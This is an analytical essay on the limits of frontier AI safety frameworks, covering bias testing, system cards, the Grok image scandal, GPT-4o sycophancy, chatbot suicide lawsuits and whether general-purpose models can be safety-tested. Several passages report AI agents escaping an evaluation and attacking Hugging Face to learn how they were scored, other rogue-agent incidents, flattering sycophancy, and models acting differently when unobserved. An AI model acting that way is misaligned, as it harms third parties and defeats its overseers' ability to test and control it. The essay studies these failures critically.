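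Interviews with ten people from AI developers suggest that reporting on bias is thin because of commercial and political pressure, though these are only a few anonymous accounts. One interviewee said that bias was "not a priority right now", given the political climate, and that the company played it down. The same person said that evaluations tend to happen when they help to sell the product, affect business figures or are legally required. Several interviewees said that offensive content gets more attention because it embarrasses the company. None of them blamed work on catastrophic risk for the thin reporting on bias. The study could not have shown that developers report more fully on catastrophic risks, because Reuel and colleagues left out tests of subjects such as biosecurity.

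A company's bias tests may not resemble real use. In *Teaching Parrots to See Red*, Shieh and Monroe-White (2025) reviewed ten sets of tests published by OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, which had all pledged to the White House in July 2023 to check their models before release. They ran no new tests on the models. They found 23 evaluations of bias or discrimination, and judged that 17 of them started from a hostile user or tried to provoke the model. For example, testers would ask for jokes about a disabled Muslim man and count a refusal as a success.

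Most people who encounter bias in a model's output did not ask for it. In earlier work, researchers asked a model for a story about a star student who helps a struggling one, and it made John the star and Maria, who had just moved from Mexico, the struggling student. The request is not offensive, and the story would not trigger a filter for toxic language. A test that scores one answer at a time will miss the bias, which appears only across many such stories, as characters with Latin American names are repeatedly the ones who need help.

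The review has limits. At least one of the documents dates from 2022, before the pledge, so it is not evidence that a company broke the pledge. All the models are now old. One of the evaluations also comes quite close to the hiring example. Anthropic asked its model to decide hypothetical cases, including whether a firm should offer an applicant a job, and varied the applicant's race, sex and age. Shieh and Monroe-White complain that the cases were invented and the answers were only yes or no. Still, a developer that ran this test on the biased hiring model might well discover the bias, but would then have no published rule about what to do next.

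### Frameworks as one part of a larger system

OpenAI answers the complaint about scope in a footnote to its *Preparedness Framework*. It writes that the rest of its safety work deals with many harms that fall short of "severe", and that it set the bar high so that the gravest risks would get attention in proportion to their size. On this view, a frontier safety framework is a specialised tool. Usage policies restrict what customers may do, content tests and filters deal with abuse and self-harm, and ordinary law deals with discrimination, fraud and the treatment of workers. A team that has to watch for a rare disaster will do it badly if it must also handle every other complaint about the product.

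This argument has considerable merit, especially for hiring. Whether a ranking is unfair depends on the job, the applicants and how the employer uses the result, and the developer of a general-purpose model usually knows none of these. Reuel and colleagues want developers to report much more, but they left finished products out of their study for that reason and expect rules for particular fields to cover them.

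The weakness of any such arrangement is that each party can assume another is doing the work. The international report by Bengio and colleagues is an example. Its 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The 2026 edition dropped all four to concentrate on risks at the frontier, and left the broader concerns to other bodies, including a new United Nations scientific panel. That decision was reasonable, and so was OpenAI's about persuasion. But the reply works only if somebody tests for the harms that the frameworks omit and a bad result has some effect.

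### What system cards report, and what can stop a release

Developers do test for several of these harms. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) covers a model that had just become the company's first to reach the Critical level for cyberattack. It also reports tests of how the model treats users under 18, in six areas that include sexual content, eating disorders, self-harm and emotional reliance on the chatbot. In other tests, simulated users hold long conversations about their mental health, and graders check every reply, because some failures appear only after many turns. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor in all of these areas. OpenAI picked difficult cases, so the scores can be used to compare models but not to estimate how often users come to harm.

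Anthropic's system cards cover a similar range. One from 2026 has about fourteen pages on child safety, suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, political bias, social bias and elections. To test for social bias, Anthropic used the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a multiple-choice exercise that Shieh and Monroe-White had criticised for its distance from real use. Some of this testing is also recent. OpenAI introduced its test sets for mental health and emotional reliance in October 2025, as its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* records, almost three years after it launched ChatGPT. Even so, it is wrong to say that developers test only for catastrophes.

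The difference lies in what happens after a bad result. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model rated High or Critical. Because of GPT-6 Astra's rating, the company encrypted its copies of the model, monitored all use of the model with tools, and paused internal work that did not comply. Before the launch, it announced that a group of testers would be the first to get the most advanced cybersecurity functions. Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview, keeping it from general release because its abilities had increased so much and giving it only to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. OpenAI's worst rating changed the terms of a release but did not prevent it, so critics could fairly call even this a weak veto.

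Poor results on present-day harms have had milder consequences. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 although it reported in their system card that the models had got worse in some respects at responding to people who talk about suicide and self-harm, and that there was room for improvement on child safety. The company dealt with most of the problem by changing its own chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions the models receive before each conversation, and put off correcting the models themselves until later training. That change does not reach people who use the models through another company's product.

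Anthropic again reported mixed results for the next version in September 2026. The model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did, and the system prompt again helped.

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, says that Anthropic disclosed the decline on self-harm quietly, under a reassuring headline. It also found comparable declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 and concluded that the problem was common to the leading developers. To Anthropic's credit, it published the result, which critics could not otherwise have cited.

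OpenAI writes that it tests its models without their outer filters to make sure their behaviour meets its "safety bar", so it might delay a release over a sufficiently bad result on self-harm. But neither of its two frameworks makes release conditional on such a result, and it is hard for an outsider to enforce an unwritten promise.

Defenders can argue that the unequal treatment is right. Holding back a model because it does slightly worse on one test deprives people of a model that may do better on others. A company can also correct a chatbot's answers about self-harm the week after release, whereas nobody can recall a method for making a pathogen once it has spread. This is essentially the reasoning behind OpenAI's criterion that a tracked harm be immediate or impossible to remedy. But a death by suicide is also impossible to remedy. The framework excludes self-harm because of its threshold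 for the number of deaths, and a developer that thinks thousands is the right number for a pandemic could still set a separate and much lower limit for its own chatbot.

Some harms cannot be measured by testing a model. Outsiders have to rely on the developer to disclose what a contractor pays the people who label violent text, or how much power a data centre draws. Reuel and colleagues found that only about 8% of developers' release reports mentioned this kind of labour. Scores for reporting environmental impact averaged zero out of 3 for Anthropic, 0.29 for OpenAI and 2.75 for Meta, which shows that developers can publish this information. One of their interviewees said that the environment had become a touchy subject, and that companies afraid of looking bad "just don't report anything".

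## Harms that occurred at developers with published frameworks

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and OpenAI had both published frameworks when their systems caused some of the most widely reported harms of 2025 and 2026. Such cases can show that a framework did not prevent a harm, but not that it caused the developer to neglect the harm, because nobody can observe what the same company would have done without a framework. They are also a biased sample, because when a framework works, as OpenAI's may have when the company repaired GPT-6.2 Astra before release, there are no victims to count.

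### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok's account to alter photographs of real women and children, for example by removing their clothes or putting them in sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) puts the number of sexualised images of women at 1.8 million or more, all made within nine days according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, estimated 3 million over eleven days, including images of men and about 23,000 images of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

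The CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made in that period. Its AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. Because the sample is large, the accuracy of the overall estimate depends mainly on the classification. The estimate for children is less certain because it rests on only about 100 images, and chance alone could shift it by a fifth in either direction. The analysis also can't establish whether the people shown had agreed, since it looked only at finished images. But even if the CCDH misjudged half of the images it counted, about 1.5 million sexualised images would remain.

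xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), which was in force when this began, dealt with malicious use and loss of control. Under malicious use, the company concentrated on requests that could lead to more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The framework's two numerical limits for release required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty. On 30 December, after the requests to Grok had begun, xAI replaced this document with its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) to comply with California's new law. Neither version had a test or limit for sexual images.

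Both versions contained provisions that might have helped. xAI had a "basic refusal policy", under which it trained its models to decline requests that showed clear intent to commit a crime with a risk of severe harm to others. Making sexual images of children is a crime in many countries, so the policy arguably covered the worst of the requests, but xAI attached no limit to it for images. xAI also presented Grok's account on X as a safety advantage because the company could watch the public exchanges there, where the images appeared, and respond quickly to risks.

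*Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* (Briefly, 2026) reports that the feature was limited to paying users on 9 January, eleven days after the CCDH's study period began. More restrictions followed after the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, called the situation disgusting and shameful, and Indonesia and Malaysia announced that they would block Grok. X restricted the feature on 14 January, though Engadget noted that people could reportedly still use the separate Grok app to undress people in photographs. Judging by the order of events, pressure from governments and the press did more to reduce the harm than the framework.

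xAI argues in its framework that nobody can foresee every use of a general-purpose model. That is true, but people had been using image generators to undress others for years, and ordinary product testing can find the problem. The American nonprofit Common Sense Media tried Grok through its app, its website and its account on X, the same routes that are open to any user. In Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), dated 22 January, it rated the overall risk "Unacceptable" because of serious safety failures, poor age checks and failing moderation. Its testers had the advantage of knowing about the scandal, but xAI had the advantage of knowing what it was about to launch.

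Adding a limit on sexual images to the framework might not have been enough, because xAI could have waived it, as it did its limit on lying. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that a week after publishing the August framework, xAI announced a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time on the honesty test, above the company's limit of 50%. xAI justified this by saying that the model was less capable than its main one and that few people would use it as a general assistant.

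The latest version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on 30 June. It covers the four risks in the European Union's code of practice, so it now includes harmful manipulation. xAI says it may also assess other risks. But half a year after the scandal, the framework still did not name sexual abuse imagery, so the critics' complaint about scope is fully justified here.

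### ChatGPT's excessive agreeableness

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered its users and, more seriously, endorsed their doubts, stoked their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, is unusually frank about how the fault reached users.

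OpenAI shapes a model's behavior by having it write many responses, scoring them on several "reward signals" such as accuracy and safety, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks the new signal, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial, weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

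Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual tests of the model's abilities and behavior, had experienced staff talk to it, and gave it to a small group of users. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also tested how its models answer questions about suicide and health. It had no release test for sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the problem, and OpenAI was researching emotional reliance, but none of this was part of the release process yet. Some of the expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the other tests looked good and the trial users liked it. The trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, a flaw it shared with the training.

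OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company had revised that month, played no visible part because it did not cover sycophancy. The company did admit that its process for reviewing general behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than its process for the risks it tracked. The admission gives critics good evidence of unequal care, but much weaker evidence that the framework caused it, because a company with no framework could also have failed to write a test for sycophancy.

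Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* contrasts the missing test with a line in the framework, "we build for safety at every step". The contrast is fair, since few readers of that line would guess that the framework left out a fault OpenAI's own staff were discussing. The problem extends beyond OpenAI. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), frameworks tend to lack a process for detecting dangers outside their fixed categories.

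OpenAI monitored use of the new version over the weekend and changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, which supports OpenAI's view that it can correct some harms after release, at least when many people notice them at once. The company then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat behavioural problems, including problems with deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It added test sets for mental health and emotional reliance in October 2025.

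### The death of Adam Raine

In private conversations, harm can go unnoticed for much longer. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, had been using ChatGPT regularly for about seven months when he died by suicide on 11 April 2025. The sycophantic update played no part, since it was released two weeks after his death. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) attributes his death to features that GPT-4o already had, such as its memory for personal details, its imitation of human warmth and its habit of affirming whatever a user felt. It alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, and that the company never used its ability to stop the conversations.

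OpenAI denies the allegations. It argues that Adam's misuse or unauthorised use of ChatGPT at least partly caused the harm, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

The parents also allege that Altman moved the launch of GPT-4o forward to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into a week, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. If this is true, OpenAI rushed even the tests that its framework covered. But that would not explain Adam's death, because the company's preparedness team was looking for catastrophic risks, and another month of testing for biological risks would hardly have changed how the model answered a distressed teenager. More red-teaming might have changed this if the testers had held long, intimate conversations like Adam's.

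On the day the parents sued, OpenAI described safeguards it hoped to improve, including how ChatGPT blocks content and how easily users can reach emergency services (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). The new mental-health tests came two months later. OpenAI's framework required none of this work. Publicity and the threat of damages probably hastened it, although OpenAI may already have been planning some of it.

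The case remains unresolved. On 3 February 2026, a San Francisco judge joined it with eleven other suits over ChatGPT and paused them all until a trial judge took over (Superior Court of California, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). OpenAI had supported this arrangement and the Raines had opposed it. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that there were about two dozen suits by July and that the plaintiffs' lawyers had told the court to expect 50 or more. On 1 December, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026) put the number of coordinated suits at 33. *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (KQED), published the same day, describes families still waiting to learn whether the law could hold the company responsible.

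### The break-in at Hugging Face

Eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026, complaining in the same lawsuits of chatbots that harm their users and of "rogue" agents, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. The states cite the July attack on Hugging Face, in which agents escaped from an evaluation of experimental models' cybersecurity skills. OpenAI found out only days later, according to the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits filed against five AI developers. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to find out how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation.

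OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers cyberattack, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers loss of control as well, so a narrow scope cannot explain this failure. The damage came from OpenAI's own test for a danger that these frameworks cover.

Timing is a better explanation, because much of what a framework requires takes effect when a developer releases a model, and these models were still experimental. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for models it rates Critical, but it first announced a Critical rating for cyberattack in September, two months after the break-in. Frameworks were also weak on this danger. The previous December, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* had described developers' measures against loss of control as "vastly underdeveloped" and noted that most developers offered research directions instead of working safeguards.

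OpenAI's later response was more drastic than anything it did about sycophancy. A spokesman said the company had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Frameworks are meant to bring about such pauses, preferably before an attack occurs. It is hard to know how much the framework contributed to this one, because the spokesman's statement came after Florida had asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight.

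Besides the break-in, the nonprofits' complaint cites press reports of an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database, and a false report to the Philadelphia police that officials attributed to a model made by Anthropic. tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme* reports that California's attorney general, who has also sued OpenAI, called the attack on Hugging Face one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that every leading developer faces the same problem.

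These events make it hard to separate present-day harms from future ones. They are present-day harms because they have identifiable victims, such as Hugging Face or a police force that receives a false tip about a murder. They are also examples of what researchers on catastrophic risk had warned about, AI systems that attack targets without instructions from anyone, and they differ from a catastrophe mainly in scale.

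This is awkward for both critics and supporters of frameworks. Better tests for cyberattack and loss of control would protect some of the ordinary users and public bodies that the critics want to defend. Supporters have to explain why, during its own testing, OpenAI failed to stop a danger it had named, studied and written rules for, and why it took days to notice.

### Character.AI, a developer without a framework

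Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters, has faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors. It appears to have had no frontier safety framework. Neither METR's *Common Elements* (March 2025) nor METR's later comparison of twelve developers includes one from the company. Character.AI was selling companionship, so it had little reason to write a policy about risks such as biological weapons.

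Two law firms that represent families suing OpenAI had already sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024. In a memorandum attached to the Superior Court of California order, the firms describe that suit as the first wrongful-death case of its kind in the country against an AI company. By the time they wrote the memorandum, they represented five more families with claims against the same defendants.

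Families have made much the same allegations against Character.AI, which has no published framework, as against OpenAI, which has one. This suggests that frameworks are not the main reason developers neglect vulnerable users, and that the causes are ones the two companies share. Both offered software that could hold long, intimate conversations at any hour, both had teenage users, and both had a commercial incentive to keep people talking.

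The comparison is rough, though. Google is a defendant in the Character.AI cases and does have a framework, although Character.AI ran the chatbot. Emotional attachment was also much more central to Character.AI's business than to OpenAI's, so Character.AI might have faced more such claims whatever policies it adopted. Comparing two companies also cannot rule out a smaller effect, in which OpenAI's work on catastrophic risk took some staff or attention away from users in distress.

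## Whether a general-purpose model can be tested for safety

After an update made ChatGPT flatter its users, OpenAI promised to test for flattery before future releases. Some critics doubt that a developer can ever test for every harm, since nobody can list in advance everything people will do with a system that responds to any request. If they are right, passing the tests shows much less than the word "safety" suggests, however many harms the tests cover.

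### Testing without a specification

Gebru and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who writes about human extinction, set out this argument in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. It starts from ordinary engineering, where engineers test a product against a specification that states what it is for, who will use it and in what conditions. A lift engineer, for instance, knows how many people the lift has to carry and can load it well past that limit to see whether the cable holds.

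Gebru and Torres write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match or exceed people at every intellectual task, and the general-purpose models that companies build on the way to it. Nobody can write a specification for a system that is supposed to do everything. Their abstract concludes that such undefined systems "cannot be appropriately tested for safety".

Gebru's first career, designing electronic circuits, helps to explain this view. She told The Markup that students learn about components as ideal tools, but real ones do not always work perfectly. Engineers therefore rely on standards that state where they may use a component, such as on a railway. She later proposed similar documentation for AI training data. According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the 2024 paper *The TESCREAL Bundle*, general-purpose models make this harder because their builders are less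 likely to document, or even understand, such large data sets.

As a remedy, Gebru and Torres propose working on "defined tasks for which we can develop safety protocols". A program that transcribes one language, or looks for tumours in one kind of scan, would qualify. Much of the rest of their paper traces the ambition to build AGI to eugenics, but a reader can reject that history and still accept the argument about testing.

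Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of cases, and testers try it on *n* cases chosen at random from real use. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, they need about 3/*p* cases in a row without a failure, which is 3,000 for a rate of 1 in 1,000 and 30,000 for 1 in 10,000. An AI developer can easily run 30,000 prompts, but the calculation holds only if the prompts are a random sample of what the system will face. A general-purpose model has no settled population of uses to sample from. Its uses change with every new customer, and attackers deliberately look for cases that testers missed.

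Gebru and Torres overstate their conclusion when they call current systems "unscoped and thus unsafe" (quoted in Jaiswal). A system that nobody can test properly may still be harmless. Their argument implies only that its developer cannot show that it is safe. That is enough for Gebru, because she wants companies to prove that a product is safe before they sell it.

### A hospital triage tool and the model beneath it

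A hospital might want an AI tool that reads a nurse's notes on each patient arriving at the emergency department and suggests how urgently a doctor should see that patient. The tool would run on a general-purpose model that the hospital rents from a developer.

The hospital's safety engineers would begin a hazard analysis by defining the conditions of use. *Toward comprehensive risk assessments* (Khlaaf, 2023) calls these conditions the operational design domain, a term also used for self-driving cars. The engineers might decide that the tool is for adults who arrive on foot, that it will handle notes in English and Spanish, and that a nurse will check every suggestion.

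Next the engineers look for ways the tool could hurt somebody. A patient having a heart attack might get a low rating and wait two hours. They work back to the possible causes. The model may have learned mostly from descriptions of men's symptoms, a nurse may have left out a blood pressure reading, or a busy nurse may be accepting every suggestion without reading it. The engineers then add safeguards, such as a rule that anyone with chest pain gets a heart tracing within ten minutes, whatever the tool suggests.

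Last, they set a limit and test the tool against it. Suppose the hospital will tolerate one low rating for every 1,000 patients who need urgent care. If the tool makes no such mistake on 3,000 urgent cases drawn at random from the hospital's records, the engineers can be 95% confident that it meets the limit for patients like those. The evidence is much weaker for smaller groups. If 5% of the patients spoke Spanish, the test included only 150 of their cases, which is enough to rule out only an error rate above about 2%, twenty times the limit. Because the hospital knows who its patients are, it can work out that it needs to collect more cases from Spanish speakers.

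A capability evaluation of the underlying model would give the hospital almost none of this information. It might measure how well the model troubleshoots virus experiments or breaks into a computer network. Neither score helps predict how the triage tool will rate a woman whose heart attack causes pain in her jaw. A high score on a medical licensing exam would not settle the question either, because the exam leaves out much of what doctors do.

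But the hospital's analysis would also miss things that the evaluators could find. Its engineers would have no reason to test whether the model can help someone get a dangerous sequence past a DNA manufacturer's screening, as SecureBio tested with GPT-6.2 Astra, because that doesn't endanger the patients in the waiting room. They also depend on the developer not changing the model. OpenAI changed how GPT-4o behaved twice within a week in April 2025, and a change like that could make all 3,000 of the hospital's test results out of date.

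### How "safety case" and "red-teaming" changed meaning

Safety engineers would call the hospital's finished argument a safety case. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) give the traditional definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. Regulators often base their approval on a safety case. Khlaaf and Myers West, who work at the AI Now Institute, accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", by which they mean keeping the vocabulary of safety engineering while replacing its methods.

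In the version of Google DeepMind's framework that Khlaaf and Myers West criticise, the company uses a safety case to set a target for how robust its safeguards should be. Traditionally, a separate decision about how much risk is tolerable determines the target, and the safety case then has to show that the system meets it. A company that sets the target and makes the case together can fit the target to the system it already has. Anthropic used the term "affirmative case" for an argument that its models would not autonomously undermine its safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. Khlaaf and Myers West object that nobody defined "autonomously", "undermine" or "catastrophe", or said how small the chance of either outcome had to be.

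Older industries do put numbers on such claims, and one scale has four safety integrity levels. At level 1, a protective system may fail between 1% and 10% of the times it is needed, and at level 4 between 0.001% and 0.01%. xAI's limit of 1 in 20 restricted questions would fall within the level 1 range, but it describes answers to a set of test questions, whereas safety integrity levels describe failures in real operation.

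The meaning of "red-teaming" has changed in a similar way. In computer security, a red team stages a realistic attack on an organisation to find out whether its defenders notice and respond. In AI, the target is usually a model's output. Khlaaf and Myers West think AI developers probably meant boundary testing or stress testing, in which engineers try extreme or unusual inputs to uncover unknown failures. Even then, they say, testers need to know how a model will be used to judge what counts as harm.

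The risk in changing a safety term's meaning is that officials who know the traditional meaning will assume that the traditional rigour comes with it. Khlaaf and Myers West take their main evidence from defence. The Pentagon created Task Force Lima to work out how to evaluate general-purpose models for military use, and the task force chose capability evaluations over established military safety practice. The US Navy's chief information officer had meanwhile warned that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases". The task force's choice shows that officials accepted the newer methods, but it is much weaker evidence that the vocabulary persuaded them.

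Khlaaf and Myers West also treat dangerous capabilities as largely speculative. That view has become as hard to defend as Gebru's doubts about what AI can do, but their criticism of borrowed terms does not depend on it.

### Who decides how safe is safe enough

A safety case needs a threshold, and somebody has to choose it. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project and later founded the American electricity industry's research institute, proposed thresholds for nuclear power. Starr (1981), in *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, suggested an upper limit of 10<sup>-4</sup> deaths per person per year, or 100 a year in a population of a million. He regarded this as the level of risk that people normally accept in everyday life. Designers would aim for 10<sup>-8</sup>, about a hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards. For a million people, that is one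 death in a century. (His abstract also gives the target as 0.1 deaths per million a year, which must be a slip in one figure or the other, since 10<sup>-8</sup> is 0.01 per million.)

Starr deliberately left a gap between the two numbers because the risk estimates could be badly wrong. Engineers cannot wait for enough reactor accidents to measure the risk directly, so they estimate it from the plant's design. He also proposed giving benefits to the people living near a plant, who bear most of the risk, and counting these benefits as part of the plant's operating cost.

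Khlaaf and Myers West adopt a division of labour between experts and the public from Starr's earlier work. In a democracy, experts only estimate the size of a risk, while elected representatives and regulators, who have to take account of public attitudes, decide how much risk to accept. Starr thought that putting technical experts in charge of that decision was a mark of an autocratic society.

Most frontier safety frameworks do not fit this model, because the company both measures the risk and decides how much of it to accept. OpenAI's threshold of "thousands of deaths" also describes how bad an outcome has to be before the company tracks it, whereas Starr's numbers limit how likely a death can be. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but that phrase does not specify whether a 1 in 100 chance of a catastrophe would be acceptable, or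 1 in a million.

Starr's distinction between two ways of valuing risk also helps explain the frameworks' narrow scope. Risk analysts now use "societal risk" for the probability of an event that kills many people, and "individual risk" for one person's chance of dying in a given year. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, democracies use a mixture. A framework concerned with mass death deals almost entirely with societal risk. A chatbot that slightly raised the risk of suicide for each of millions of teenagers could do great harm without causing an event that falls within the framework's scope.

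The comparison with nuclear power has limits. Starr came from the industry, so measuring a risk and deciding about it were never as separate as in his theory, although the decision did rest with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which published safety goals in 1983. More seriously, nuclear engineers can estimate how often pumps and valves fail and combine the figures, while AI researchers have nothing comparable for a model, and still less for the people who might misuse it. Public decisions would make the thresholds more legitimate, but they wouldn't make the tests more accurate. If a legislature set a limit of 10<sup>-6</sup>, nobody could currently show that a general-purpose model met it.

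Choosing a threshold is only the most visible value judgement in a test. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, find others in the metrics, including whose harms and whose safety a test covers and which languages and social groups it accounts for. The hospital in the example makes one such judgement if it reports only the average error rate, which could hide a much higher rate among Spanish speakers. OpenAI makes another when it measures biological assistance against the tools of 2021, because a later baseline would make the same model look less dangerous.

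Abdu and Jacobs explain that in most industries, engineers test a product against a standard that experts and affected groups have already debated. AI companies and politicians often describe evaluations as if they were such standards, but in AI the tests came first and there is little agreement on which ones are appropriate. A developer can therefore choose the tests that suit it and still appear to have met an objective requirement. Abdu and Jacobs accept a role for evaluations in governing AI, but they want public agreement on standards to come first. They also want specialists in each harm and people affected by the systems to help decide what the tests measure.

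### What evaluators say about their own tests

Many evaluators agree with the critics on the central point. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make results informative outside the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who led the study of developers' release reports, said that researchers had not worked out how to effectively evaluate even the simplest form of AI. Each step from a bare model to a complete product, and then to several agents working together, adds sources of variation that can change the result.

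Developers have admitted much the same. In testimony that Abdu and Jacobs quote, Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 that the testing and auditing of AI was "in its infancy" compared with that of aircraft and cars. He added that it was hard to discover everything a system might do wrong without releasing it widely, which implies that the public takes part in the testing.

Unlike a lift, a model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that developers were "losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where the models believe nobody is watching, according to NPR. The test cases in the arithmetic above would then not be a fair sample, even if testers copied them word for word from real use.

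For several years, evaluators could avoid these difficulties by showing that a model lacked a dangerous ability. If a model cannot do something dangerous at all, it does not matter who uses it or for what, so a test of a single ability can cover every setting. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported in January 2025 that developers had been relying on this argument from incapacity to justify their releases. The argument was never conclusive, because a low score may only mean that the testers did not draw out the model's full ability. But it did answer Gebru and Torres, at least for the dangers that someone had thought to test.

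The argument that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities was already weakening when Transformer described it. LAB-Bench, a test of biological skills, came out in July 2024. By September, an OpenAI model had scored 75% at correcting errors in laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for experts with internet access. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, expected arguments from incapacity to fail within a year. OpenAI's own risk ratings now rule out such arguments for biology and cyberattack.

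Developers now have to show that their safeguards will work, which is harder. Some evaluators use "control evaluations", in which a red team works out how an uncooperative model might get round the safeguards, and the evaluators check whether the model could carry out the plan. Shlegeris compares this to a bank that assumes some of its tellers are dishonest and designs its procedures around that. Such tests are closer to traditional safety engineering because they examine a model together with its monitoring and access rules. They also depend much more on the setting, since safeguards that work in one product may be missing from another. The criticism by Gebru and Torres has become more accurate since they published it, as models have become more capable.

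### What tests of a model can still establish

A test can reveal a danger even if it cannot prove safety, because a single clear failure is enough to show that a safeguard does not work as intended. SecureBio, for example, did not need a random sample of all the ways people use ChatGPT to find that a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without its outer filters refused only 2.1% of certain requests. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a nonprofit research group, told NPR that evaluations are among the best evidence the industry has about safety, but that it is hard to know at any given moment whether they are sufficient.

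Capability evaluations are also less vague than Gebru and Torres's argument implies. OpenAI's High threshold for biology identifies a type of person, a task and a point of comparison, so it specifies a danger, though not a product. Testers can reasonably assess a model against it, but they cannot list every danger, and a good result on three or four is no evidence about the rest.

Other evaluators could test each use separately, as the hospital does. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University has published a paper recommending that organisations deploying AI assess and reduce the risks of particular uses. Car makers already divide the work with their suppliers under their safety standard, ISO 26262. As the software company Codethink explains, the standard allows for a "Safety Element out of Context", a part that could go into many different cars. The supplier states its assumptions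 about how car makers will use the part, and each car maker has to check that those assumptions hold. This follows a principle that Codethink quotes from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, that a component can be safe in one system and unsafe in another.

A model developer could follow the same practice, and usage policies are a rough start. It would suit hospitals, banks and employers, which know what they want the model for and can test it on their own cases. But it would work badly for ChatGPT, where Adam Raine's conversations took place, because OpenAI sells the chatbot directly to the public and no organization in between defines its use.

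Testing each use also cannot replace testing the model itself, because people who want to cause harm ignore the intended use. A developer may state that its model is for office work, but anyone who gets past the safeguards can still draw on the model's knowledge of viruses. Faults in the model can also spread to the systems built on it. *GPAI Policy Brief (2023)*, which urged the European Union to cover general-purpose AI broadly in its AI Act, quotes a draft definition that describes such systems as ones that can be built into other AI systems. If every hospital and bank tested only its own tool, each might find the same flaw separately, and none would check whether the model could help someone make weapons.

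The narrow systems that Gebru and Torres propose would avoid much of this problem, since a model that can only sort patients by urgency cannot help anyone plan a cyberattack. The face-analysis programs that Gebru had earlier examined with Buolamwini had a defined task and were still unfair. But because each photograph had a right answer, the two researchers could measure the error and publish a figure that the companies had to respond to. Narrow systems can also be dangerous, since a program built only to design medicines could help someone design a poison.

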